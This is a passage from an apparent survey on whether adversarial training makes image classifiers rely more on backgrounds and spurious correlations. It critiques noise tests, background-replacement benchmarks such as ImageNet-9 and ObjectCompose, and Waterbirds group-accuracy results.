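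The ℓ∞ prediction is harder to test than the ℓ2 one. A neural network builds its own features from the pixels, and nobody can tell their scale or separability by looking at a photograph. If ℓ∞ training increased or decreased reliance on a spurious feature, one could explain either result afterwards by assuming a suitable scale. Comparing the two norms is a better test. If the theories apply to images, models trained against ℓ2 attacks should depend on backgrounds more than standard models do, and ℓ∞ training should have a weaker or less consistent effect.

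## Noise tests that compare sensitivity to objects and to backgrounds

In 2022, overlapping teams at the University of Maryland added random noise to photographs, either on the object or on everything around it, and compared how much accuracy classifiers lost in each case. Robust models appeared to depend more on the surroundings than standard models did. Later that year, Moayeri and colleagues built their linear theory to explain this unexpected result.

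### Relative foreground sensitivity

If a model does not use a region of an image, noise in that region should not change its answers. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) applied this premise in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, using masks that show which pixels belong to the object. For each pixel value, they drew a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They added these numbers only inside the mask to make a noisy foreground, or only outside it to make a noisy background, and then clipped all values to the range from 0 to 1.

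Let *a*<sub>fg</sub> be a model's accuracy with noise on the foreground and *a*<sub>bg</sub> its accuracy with noise on the background. If the model depends mainly on the object, noise on the object does more damage, so *a*<sub>bg</sub> is higher. The raw difference is a poor way to compare models, because some tolerate any noise better than others. A model that noise hardly affects will show a small difference wherever it finds its evidence, and so will a model that fails under any noise at all. Relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS, therefore divides the difference by the largest one possible at the model's average accuracy under noise, *ā*:

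$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{fg}+a_{bg}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given *ā*, since both accuracies lie between 0 and 1. If *ā* is above one half, the difference is largest when *a*<sub>bg</sub> is 1, which makes *a*<sub>fg</sub> equal to 2*ā* − 1 and the difference equal to 2(1 − *ā*). If *ā* is below one half, the difference is largest when *a*<sub>fg</sub> is 0, and it equals 2*ā*. RFS therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more dependence on the object relative to the background.

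Suppose a model is right on 90% of images with noisy backgrounds and 60% of images with noisy objects. The difference is 30 points. Its average accuracy is 75%, and the largest possible difference at that average is 50 points, so its RFS is 30/50 = 0.6. A second model tolerates noise better and scores 96% and 84%. Its difference is 12 points, but the largest possible difference at its average of 90% is 20 points, so its RFS is also 0.6.

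### RIVAL10

Moayeri, Pope and their co-authors computed RFS on RIVAL10, a dataset they made for the purpose. It has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes that match those of CIFAR-10, such as bird, ship and truck. Each class combines two ImageNet classes; "cat", for example, contains Persian and Egyptian cats. Paid workers outlined the object in every picture, along with visible attributes such as wings, wheels or horns.

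The models had learned ImageNet's thousand classes, so the team froze each network and trained only a linear probe, a new final linear layer that uses the network's existing features to predict these ten. Every model then classified more than 90% of the unaltered test images correctly. The team tested seven noise levels, from σ = 30/255 to 210/255, with ten random draws per image at each level, or about 350,000 trials per model.

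The robust models were ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks. They had the lowest RFS of all the groups, much lower than standard ResNets, and training budgets of 1 and 3 gave similar scores. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by making it match two altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest score. The object's class also had a large effect. Ships and birds often had low or negative scores, and the team found that models used water and coasts to classify ships, and twigs and branches to classify birds.

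Noise of a given σ has a larger ℓ2 norm in a large region than in a small one, which could have biased the comparison. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise of equal ℓ2 norm in both regions and found almost the same pattern.

They also replaced the whole background with plain grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy. They then trained new linear probes on the greyed images to test whether the frozen features still contained enough information about the object. Only transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, could classify the greyed images with the new probes without losing accuracy. This suggests that in a ResNet, robust or not, changing the background also disturbs the features that describe the object.

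The team also used GradCAM, a common method, to make saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the regions that most influence a model's answer. On average, the highlighted regions overlapped with the object to a similar degree in all models, despite the large differences in RFS, and robust ResNets did well on some measures of overlap. Moayeri, Pope and their co-authors concluded that saliency maps may miss part of a model's sensitivity. The two methods measure different things, since a heatmap shows which regions influence the answer but not how much accuracy the model would lose without them. Still, the heatmaps do not support the finding of greater background use in RIVAL10, which rests on altered images alone.

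### Salient ImageNet-1M

RIVAL10 covers only 20 of ImageNet's thousand classes, and outlining objects by hand in all of them would be expensive. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had found a cheaper way to make masks with a robust network. They used a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3, in which the neurons just before the output layer often respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. Five workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose the main object, the neuron counted as core for that class, and otherwise as spurious. The neuron's heatmap then served as a mask on other images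 of the class.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended this from 232 classes to all 1,000. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron to be spurious. In a second check, workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing across many images for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones.

The team used only the core masks because they were more reliable, and treated everything outside them as spurious. They also widened each mask, since many covered only part of the object. Core accuracy is a model's accuracy with noise outside the widened mask, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise inside the mask. Putting these two numbers into the RFS formula gives relative core sensitivity, or RCS. The test used 226,946 images and a single noise level, σ = 0.25. Most models needed no linear probe, because the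 task was still the original thousand-class one.

Among the 42 models tested, average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, and 0.23 for transformers. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The first figure is the average of a standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the second is the average of four robust versions:

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Points lost to noise around the object | Points lost to noise on the object | RCS |
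|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, robust, ε = 1 | 86.4% | 11.1 | 47.4 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, robust, ε = 3 | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, robust, ε = 1 | 91.7% | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, robust, ε = 3 | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 |

The whole drop comes from the two models with a budget of 3. Those with a budget of 1 scored slightly higher than their standard counterparts. Scores also vary widely among standard networks. A ResNet-34, which is between the other two in size, scored 0.57. The average drop of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the drops of 0.10 to 0.16 at the larger budget are more substantial.

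### Twenty robust models and two attack norms

These early tests included only a few robust models, all trained against ℓ2 attacks. In September 2022, Moayeri and colleagues assembled a larger suite of twenty from a public collection of robust ImageNet networks. The suite has one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). The team compared these models with a standard model of each size.

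The two series of budgets reduce accuracy on unaltered images by similar amounts. The standard ResNet-50 has 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.8% for the fourth model in the ℓ2 series and 63.9% for the fourth in the ℓ∞ series. Comparing models at the same position in each series therefore roughly isolates the effect of the norm.

Under ℓ2, both RFS and RCS fell as the budget rose. Under ℓ∞, RFS fell on RIVAL10 but RCS did not fall on Salient ImageNet-1M. Results were similar for ten robust versions of a wider ResNet-50, where RCS again fell less consistently than RFS. The team also tested one ℓ2 model with a budget of 3 for each of five other kinds of network, and reported lower foreground and core sensitivity than in the standard versions.

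The ℓ2 results match the prediction of the linear theory. In the same theory, ℓ∞ training favours a spurious feature only if its scale is large, so Moayeri and colleagues conjectured that the ℓ∞ results are split because spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M than in RIVAL10. A small change to a background may be enough to make it fit a wrong class in Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand finely divided classes. The change would have to be larger in RIVAL10, whose ten classes mostly have very different backgrounds.

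One difficulty for the conjecture is that both tests used the same networks, all adversarially trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, so the number of classes during adversarial training cannot explain the difference. Only the linear probe for RIVAL10 was trained on ten classes, and it was trained without attacks. The conjecture could still hold in another form if the 20 ImageNet classes behind RIVAL10, which include airliners and ocean liners, have background features of unusually large scale, but Moayeri and colleagues did not measure the scale of any background feature. The two tests also differ in their masks, noise levels and images, any of which might explain the result.

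### Whether noise measures reliance

A loss of accuracy when noise is added to a region shows that a model's answer depends on the pixels there, but not that the model was using the region as evidence for the label. Speckled noise is itself a pattern, and it can activate the model's feature detectors even if the model had been ignoring what the noise covers, such as a lake behind a bird. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), some of whom had helped to develop the noise tests on Salient ImageNet, made a similar criticism of those tests in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They argued that behaviour on such unnatural images may not match behaviour when a real background changes, and that the results varied too much with the strength and norm of the noise.

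Noise tests can also miss features that a model relies on, because random changes largely cancel out over a wide area. With σ = 0.25, the average of 10,000 pixel values typically moves by only 0.25/√10,000 = 0.0025, about a twelfth of how far an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 could move it. A classifier that recognised waterbirds by the average blueness of the picture would therefore lose almost no accuracy under this noise, even though it relied entirely on the background. Colours that cover large areas are the kind of spurious feature that adversarial training is least likely to remove, so noise tests may underestimate how much robust models use them. This is less of a problem at the highest noise levels in RIVAL10, because clipping the pixel values pushes strong colours toward grey.

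The results above depend heavily on the normalisation, which is meant to remove differences in noise tolerance. The robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 lost 5.1 points of accuracy with noise around the object and 25.7 with noise on it, while the standard model lost 7.8 and 34.6. By the method's premise, the robust model was therefore less sensitive to the surroundings in absolute terms. Its RCS is lower because the gap between its accuracies under the two kinds of noise is a smaller fraction of the maximum the formula allows.

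That maximum assumes that a model could reach 100% accuracy with noise around the object. The robust model was right on only 82% of the images without any noise, so lower clean accuracy can lower RCS by itself. A simple alternative is to calculate what share of the two losses combined comes from noise around the object. This share is 18% for the standard ResNet-50 and 16% for the robust one, and 15% for the standard ResNet-18 and 20% for the robust one. By this measure, adversarial training with a budget of 3 slightly reduced the relative effect of the surroundings in the ResNet-50 and increased it in the ResNet-18.

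Wang, Moayeri and colleagues doubted that losses under noise allow a fair comparison between different kinds of model, since some recent networks had already seen noisy images in training. Adversarial training is not quite the same as training on noise of this strength. Noise with σ = 0.25 over a full colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 length of about 97, far beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3. The budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a robust model will withstand such noise, and how well it does has to be measured.

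### Masks taken from a robust network

The masks in Salient ImageNet-1M mark the image regions that one robust ResNet-50 relied on. If a standard model recognises a bird by a fine plumage texture that the robust network does not use, the mask may omit that texture, and the test would then count the standard model's sensitivity to noise there as sensitivity to the background. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarially trained network may miss core features and rely more on spurious ones. This bias in the masks would raise the scores of robust models relative to standard ones. The low scores at a budget of 3 would then be more convincing, but the bias could also hide a fall in RCS under ℓ∞.

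Widening the masks reduces this problem, but the "core" region can then include a good deal of nearby background, such as the branch under a bird. Singla and colleagues extend each mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, on images 224 pixels wide.

The team also used the robust network to help choose the test images, selecting those that most strongly activated its neurons. The robust ResNet-18 with a budget of 3 correctly classifies 53% of ordinary ImageNet test images but 81% of the selected ones, compared with 70% and 85% for the standard ResNet-18. The selection therefore seems to favour images that are easy for robust networks. RIVAL10 avoids both problems because people outlined its objects, and the robust models scored lower on it under both norms.

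### Alternatives to noise

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues compared natural photographs instead of using noise. They used the neurons that workers had judged spurious to rank the images in each class. For example, otters in rippling water ranked near the top and otters on land near the bottom. For the 357 classes with at least one such neuron, they compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images in ImageNet's validation set.

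All 89 models were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked images than on the high-ranked ones. The team fitted a line to predict accuracy on the low-ranked images from accuracy on the high-ranked ones, which partly accounts for differences in overall accuracy. Robust ResNets fell furthest below that line. This supports the noise results without using altered images, but the ranking comes from the neurons of a robust ResNet-50, and other robust ResNets may be especially sensitive to the same cues. The team replied that the classes with large gaps were mostly the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

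More recent work has moved toward removing or replacing the cue. *Corner Cases* (2025) erased the objects from ImageNet pictures, filled in the gaps, and checked for which classes a model could still name the missing object. A correct answer is direct evidence, which noise tests cannot provide, that the background alone can indicate the label. The paper then pasted objects from other classes, such as Chihuahuas and box turtles, onto backgrounds from classes that had been highly predictable without the object, such as volleyball and gondola.

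Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each image with a matched version that lacked the spurious cue and measured how far the score for the predicted class fell. They worked mainly with Waterbirds and with UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the scene and an accompanying object are spurious cues. They then ran the original image through the network again and, one layer at a time, replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the matched image. This undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

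Their study is relevant to the heatmaps used to judge robust models, although it was not about those models. GradCAM maps and the Salient ImageNet masks usually come from a network's late layers. If background information has already spread by those layers, a highlighted patch over the bird may partly reflect the water around it.

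## Tests with replaced backgrounds and unusual settings

When noise is added to a background, accuracy may fall because of the noise itself, so a more direct test of whether a model relies on the background is to paste the same object onto another real one. If a model stops recognising a fish when grass replaces the water behind it, the model was using the water. Researchers have tried this on robust models with composite images, and have also tested them on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Robust models mostly lost more accuracy than standard ones, especially after ℓ2 training, but they are also less accurate to begin with, which makes the size of the loss hard to interpret.

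### How ImageNet-9 works

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class. The team made composite versions of these images in three steps:

1. Cut out the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings.
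2. Make an empty background from another photograph by removing the rectangle that contains its object and filling the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture.
3. Paste the object onto the empty background.

They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might introduce its own associations, such as adding an insect to a flower. They also checked the test images by hand and discarded bad cut-outs.

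The most relevant composite sets here are MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND. In MIXED-SAME, each object gets a background from another image of its own class, so a fish might get the water from a different fish photograph. In MIXED-RAND, the background comes from a random class. The background gap is accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus accuracy on MIXED-RAND. Both sets have rough edges and small traces of the old background, so comparing them with each other, rather than with the original photographs, removes most of the effect of the editing.

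Backgrounds alone helped networks predict the label. Networks trained only on images with the object removed classified roughly 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. As expected, training on MIXED-RAND, where the background is unrelated to the label, removed the gap between MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND accuracy. A network trained this way scored 71.3% and 71.5% respectively, but its accuracy on the original photographs was lower, at 73.2% instead of 86.0%.

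Xiao and colleagues also tried to shrink the gap with adversarial training and reported that it "does not help". They did not pursue the question further.

### Background gaps of the robust ResNets

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues measured the gap for the twenty robust ResNets from their noise tests. They did not have to train the models further, because they could map each prediction from the original thousand classes to one of the nine broad classes.

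Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger background gap than the standard model of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The gap generally grew with the attack budget. The team also computed a relative gap, which is the background gap as a percentage of accuracy on MIXED-SAME. It was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 5 and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

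These counts are a coarse summary. With 4,050 test images, the sampling error on a single accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, so a model could be counted as having a "larger gap" because of a difference that is mostly chance. The ten models for each norm are also closely related, since they are two networks, each trained at five budgets.

The difference between the norms is more informative, because models at the same position in the two series have similar accuracy. If low accuracy alone widened the gap, both series should show a wider gap about equally often. The pattern also matches the linear theory's prediction.

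The theory also implies that a background which matches the label should be especially useful under attack. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on MIXED-SAME or MIXED-RAND. They tested each copy on the kind of image it had been tuned on, both clean and attacked with the norm and budget of the model's original training. Every model did better with matching backgrounds, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack than on clean images. So backgrounds contain evidence that survives small attacks, but this result alone does not show that a robust model uses that evidence without such fine-tuning.

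### Lower accuracy as a confounder

Adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.80% to 56.13%. Such a large drop could distort the background gap in either direction. A weaker model has less accuracy to lose, which tends to make the gap smaller. But it may also recognise objects less well and rely more on context, which would make the gap larger even if adversarial training had no effect beyond lowering accuracy.

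An invented example shows how the choice of comparison can change the conclusion:

| Model | Accuracy, same-class backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate standard model | 80% | 72% | 8 | 10.0% |
| Robust model | 60% | 53% | 7 | 11.7% |
| Less accurate standard model | 60% | 50% | 10 | 16.7% |

The robust model depends on backgrounds less than the more accurate standard model when measured by the absolute gap, but more when measured by the relative gap. It depends on them less than a standard model of equal accuracy by both measures.

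This problem occurs with real networks. The least accurate of the five standard ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues tested was a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Its gap was 13.6 points, or 19.5% of its accuracy on MIXED-SAME. The robust ResNet-50 had a slightly smaller relative gap, 18.9%, although it was almost 12 points less accurate on ImageNet. The robust model's relative gap is therefore not unusual compared with the MobileNet's.

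The MobileNet is a poor comparison, however, because the gap also depends heavily on the type of network. Two of the other standard networks had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.6%) but gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points. A fairer comparison would use a standard ResNet-50 made less accurate in some other way.

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. They trained ResNet-50s on nine-class datasets of different sizes, the largest sixteen times the smallest. More data raised accuracy on every test set but left the absolute gap almost unchanged. The less accurate ResNet-50s must therefore have had a larger relative gap, which is the absolute gap divided by accuracy.

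The 2022 figures can be roughly corrected for the robust model's lower accuracy. ImageNet accuracy was about a quarter lower for the ℓ2 model with a budget of 5 than for the standard ResNet-50. If accuracy on MIXED-SAME fell by the same proportion, the same absolute gap would give a relative gap of about 13.1%, up from 9.7%. The measured relative gap was 18.9%, which implies an absolute gap about 44% larger than the standard model's. The true increase may be greater, because accuracy on nine broad classes probably falls by less than a quarter. A model that mistakes one breed of dog for another still gets the broad class right.

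So lower accuracy probably explains only part of the doubling in the relative gap. The correction assumes that adversarial training and a shortage of data lower accuracy in comparable ways, which nobody has established. Still, the absolute gap was larger in nine of ten comparisons, which is reasonable evidence that ℓ2 training increased reliance on backgrounds. The ℓ∞ results show no clear direction.

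### ObjectNet against ImageNet-C

Composite images look artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes. The objects appear in unusual places, at odd angles and from unfamiliar viewpoints, and 113 of the classes are also in ImageNet. For comparison, they used ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ordinary ImageNet pictures. These corruptions degrade the whole image but leave each object in its usual setting.

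The team divided each model's accuracy on each test by its accuracy on ImageNet, to allow for the lower accuracy of robust models. This ratio was about the same for robust and standard models on ImageNet-C, but lower for robust models on ObjectNet. The team inferred that adversarial training hurts performance in new settings only when those settings break spurious correlations, and that it does so because robust models rely more on spurious features.

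ObjectNet does not isolate backgrounds well enough to show that a robust model relies on them more than a standard model does. A robust model could do badly on it because it handles rotated objects poorly. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) lists further differences: ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, and the objects vary more in contrast, scale and how much of them is hidden. Any of these could reduce a robust model's accuracy more than a standard model's.

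The ratio is also an unreliable control. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that ImageNet accuracy closely predicts ObjectNet accuracy, with an r² of 0.95 for standard models. The relationship is linear only after each accuracy *p* is converted to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the ratio of the two accuracies generally varies even among models that fall on the line.

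Suppose, for simplicity, that the odds of a correct answer on ObjectNet are always one fifth of the odds on ImageNet. A model with 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet then scores 38.5% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.51, while a model with 56.1% scores 20.4%, a ratio of 0.36. The second ratio is more than a quarter lower, although the same rule applies to both models. Part of the lower ObjectNet ratio for robust models is therefore expected from their lower ImageNet accuracy alone.

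The steady ratio on ImageNet-C has the opposite problem. Taori and colleagues also measured average accuracy over 38 corruptions, including all those in ImageNet-C. Dividing their figures by ImageNet accuracy gives the last column below:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, robust, ℓ2, ε = 3 | 57.9% | 31.8% | 0.55 |
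| ResNet-50, robust, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 0.52 |
| ShuffleNet (small version), standard | 60.6% | 23.6% | 0.39 |
| AlexNet, standard | 56.5% | 21.6% | 0.38 |

The robust models have roughly the same ratio as the standard ResNet-50, as in the 2022 study. But standard models with similarly low ImageNet accuracy have much lower ratios, so the robust models are unusually good on corrupted images for their accuracy, perhaps because training against small pixel changes also helps with noise and blur. ImageNet-C is therefore not a neutral baseline, and the contrast with ObjectNet may come as much from this advantage as from any weakness with backgrounds.

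Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids the ratio. They call it effective robustness, and it compares a model's accuracy on the new test with the accuracy that standard models of equal ImageNet accuracy would have:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function β is the line fitted to the standard models. A model on the line scores zero, and a model that relies too much on broken correlations should fall below the line. Among the nonstandard models, robustness to attacks correlated at −0.19 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. The negative sign agrees with the result from Moayeri and colleagues, but the correlation is weak, and many of those models had never had adversarial training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also found that accuracy on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-C follows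 clean accuracy closely. Once clean accuracy is taken into account, ObjectNet therefore adds little to the evidence from ImageNet-9.

### Wide ResNet-50 and five other architectures

Moayeri and colleagues repeated the background tests on ten robust versions of Wide ResNet-50, which has twice as many channels in its inner layers as an ordinary ResNet-50. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, the absolute background gap was 50% larger than in the standard version, although ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 77.0% to 60.9%. The 50% figure needs no correction for the relative measure, and it is close to the 44% estimated above for the ordinary ResNet-50. ObjectNet accuracy again fell by more than the drop in ImageNet accuracy seemed to explain, but the same doubts about ratios apply.

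Some of the robust Wide ResNets had smaller absolute gaps than the standard one. The team suggested that this might be partly because the robust networks were less accurate and so had less accuracy to lose. That can explain little at the smallest budgets, because training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 lowered the wide network's ImageNet accuracy by only about one point.

The team also considered that ℓ∞ training might really reduce reliance on backgrounds in some of these cases, and acknowledged that their theory cannot explain such a reduction. The later Gaussian-mixture model of Wang and colleagues allows one under certain conditions, but nobody has measured whether the networks with smaller gaps meet those conditions.

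The remaining replications used the five other ℓ2-trained networks from the noise tests: ShuffleNet, MobileNetV2, VGG16, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50. As with the ResNets, the team reported larger background gaps and lower ObjectNet ratios than in the standard versions. The ℓ2 result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ResNets, but these replications did not test ℓ∞-trained networks.

Accuracy is a confounder here too, because the robust versions lost 10 to 21 points on ImageNet. The team compared each robust network only with the standard network of the same type. Matching networks by accuracy would pair, for example, the robust DenseNet-161 (67.0%) with the standard MobileNetV2 (65.3%), but then the networks would differ in type.

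### Newer background tests

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024), a more recent benchmark, keeps the object's pixels from an ImageNet photograph and uses an image generator to draw a new background from a text description. In one version, the description was an automatic caption of the original picture, so the new background resembled the old one. In others, the description specified a strongly coloured or textured background.

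They tested robust versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 alongside standard networks. The table gives accuracy for three ResNet-50s and for ViT-T, a small standard transformer:

| Model | Original images | Caption-matched background | Coloured background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, robust, ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
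| ResNet-50, robust, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 72.4% | 67.9% | 39.5% | 43.4% |
| ViT-T, standard | 95.5% | 85.5% | 67.1% | 64.7% |

With caption-matched backgrounds, the ℓ∞-trained model with the larger budget lost 4.5 points, about as much as the standard ResNet-50. When coloured backgrounds replaced the caption-matched ones, the standard ResNet-50 lost a further 5.7 points, the two ℓ∞-trained models lost 17.1 and 28.4, and the robust ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 31.5. So in this test, unlike on ImageNet-9, ℓ∞ training was also associated with a clearly larger loss.

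The model with a budget of 0.5/255 is only about two points less accurate than a standard ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images, so its lower accuracy can hardly explain a loss three times as large.

The choice of images may explain some of this difference. Malik and colleagues started from photographs that seven standard networks, including this ResNet-50, usually classified correctly, which favoured standard models over robust ones. Yet ViT-T, also one of the seven, lost 18.4 points between caption-matched and coloured backgrounds, more than the robust ResNet-50 with nearly equal accuracy on the original images. As on ImageNet-9, the type of network can matter as much as adversarial training.

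It is also unclear whether the loss reflects reliance on the usual background. Unlike grass behind a fish, a bright red or heavily patterned background does not belong to another class, and it may simply confuse a robust model, as speckled noise may. ImageNet-9 is therefore a better test of spurious correlation, though the newer benchmark has more natural-looking edges, and results on it show that robust models can be very fragile when the surroundings change.

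Malik and colleagues also adjusted the generator to produce backgrounds that fooled a standard ResNet-50. Robust models classified between 11% and 32% of these images correctly, and the other standard networks scored between 14% and 32%. Training against small pixel changes gave the robust models no clear advantage when the whole background could change.

*Corner Cases* still cites the 2022 study for the claim that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious correlations. A search found no background tests of adversarially trained transformers published between 2024 and 2026. The large difference between ViT-T and the standard ResNet-50 suggests that results from robust ResNets may not carry over to these transformers.

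## Accuracy on minority groups: Waterbirds, CelebA and subpopulation shift

ImageNet photographs contain many spurious correlations whose exact strengths are unknown. Waterbirds has one main correlation of known strength, because Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. Researchers can train a classifier on these pictures and measure how often it fails when the background doesn't match the bird. On Waterbirds, robust features from ℓ2 training were again associated with a larger drop in accuracy on mismatched backgrounds. Adversarial training on the biased pictures themselves made little measurable difference.

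### Linear probes on frozen robust features

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues froze their twenty robust ResNets and trained a linear probe on each, using the Waterbirds training set. They trained each probe for ten epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

They then divided the test images into a majority half, with landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and a minority half, with the two mismatched combinations. The team measured the accuracy gap between the majority and minority halves. All ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the standard model of the same size, but only six of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The gap grew almost steadily with the attack budget. The team reported the same general pattern for robust versions of Wide ResNet-50 and the five other kinds of network.

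On ImageNet-9 the corresponding counts were nine and five out of ten. Both tests used the same networks, so they are not independent evidence, but the difference between the norms also appeared with new objects, new backgrounds and a new final layer.

A larger gap can have more than one cause. How much a probe trained on biased pictures relies on the background depends on how clearly the features describe the background compared with the bird. Adversarial training may blur the fine plumage detail that separates some species, and the probe would then rely more on the background even if the features described it no better than before. In the Gaussian mixture of Wang and Wang, making the core feature less separable lowered accuracy on balanced data in this way. The Waterbirds result may therefore reflect a loss of information about birds rather than a bias toward backgrounds.

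### Why a larger gap can go with a higher worst-group accuracy

The majority-minority gap and worst-group accuracy are different measures, and one can improve while the other worsens. One reason is that each half of the test set mixes two groups of unequal size. There are 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so landbirds on water make up 78% of the minority half. The other 22% are waterbirds on land, the group with only 56 training images. A model can do badly on this group without lowering the minority average much.

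The invented models below show what can happen. All figures are percentages, and the group sizes are those of the real test set.

| Model | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Majority half | Minority half | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 90 | 84 | 50 | 96 | 76 | 20 | 50 |
| Model A, readier to answer "waterbird" | 96 | 94 | 76 | 62 | 96 | 73 | 23 | 62 |
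| Always answers "landbird" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows roughly what happens if Model A keeps the same features but has a lower threshold for predicting "waterbird". Its accuracy rises on waterbirds and falls on landbirds. Because landbirds are more numerous, the gap grows from 20 to 23 points, while worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 62%. The classifier in the last row, which does not use the image, has no gap and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

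Papers also define "gap" differently. *FairerCLIP* (2024), for example, defines it as average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, which gives another number for the same model.

Moayeri and colleagues plotted accuracy for the two halves but did not report worst-group accuracy. Their result is good evidence that ℓ2 models lose more accuracy when backgrounds are mismatched, but it doesn't show whether the worst group did worse. A search found no worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds or any similar dataset for probes on features from adversarially trained ImageNet models.

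### Adversarial training on the biased data

In a second design, researchers adversarially train the network on the biased dataset itself. Chiu and Ma (2022) did this on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

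Chiu and Ma tried a third design that trains with group labels as well as attacks. It builds on group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training and validation image (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Sagawa and colleagues added early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights because a large network can memorise the few minority images.

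Adversarial group DRO adds an attack inside the group objective. With *P<sub>g</sub>* standing for the distribution of images in group *g*, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a batch of its images.
2. Attack the images with projected gradient descent.
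3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(0.01 × the loss on the attacked images), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the network on the attacked images, with the size of the update in proportion to the group's weight.

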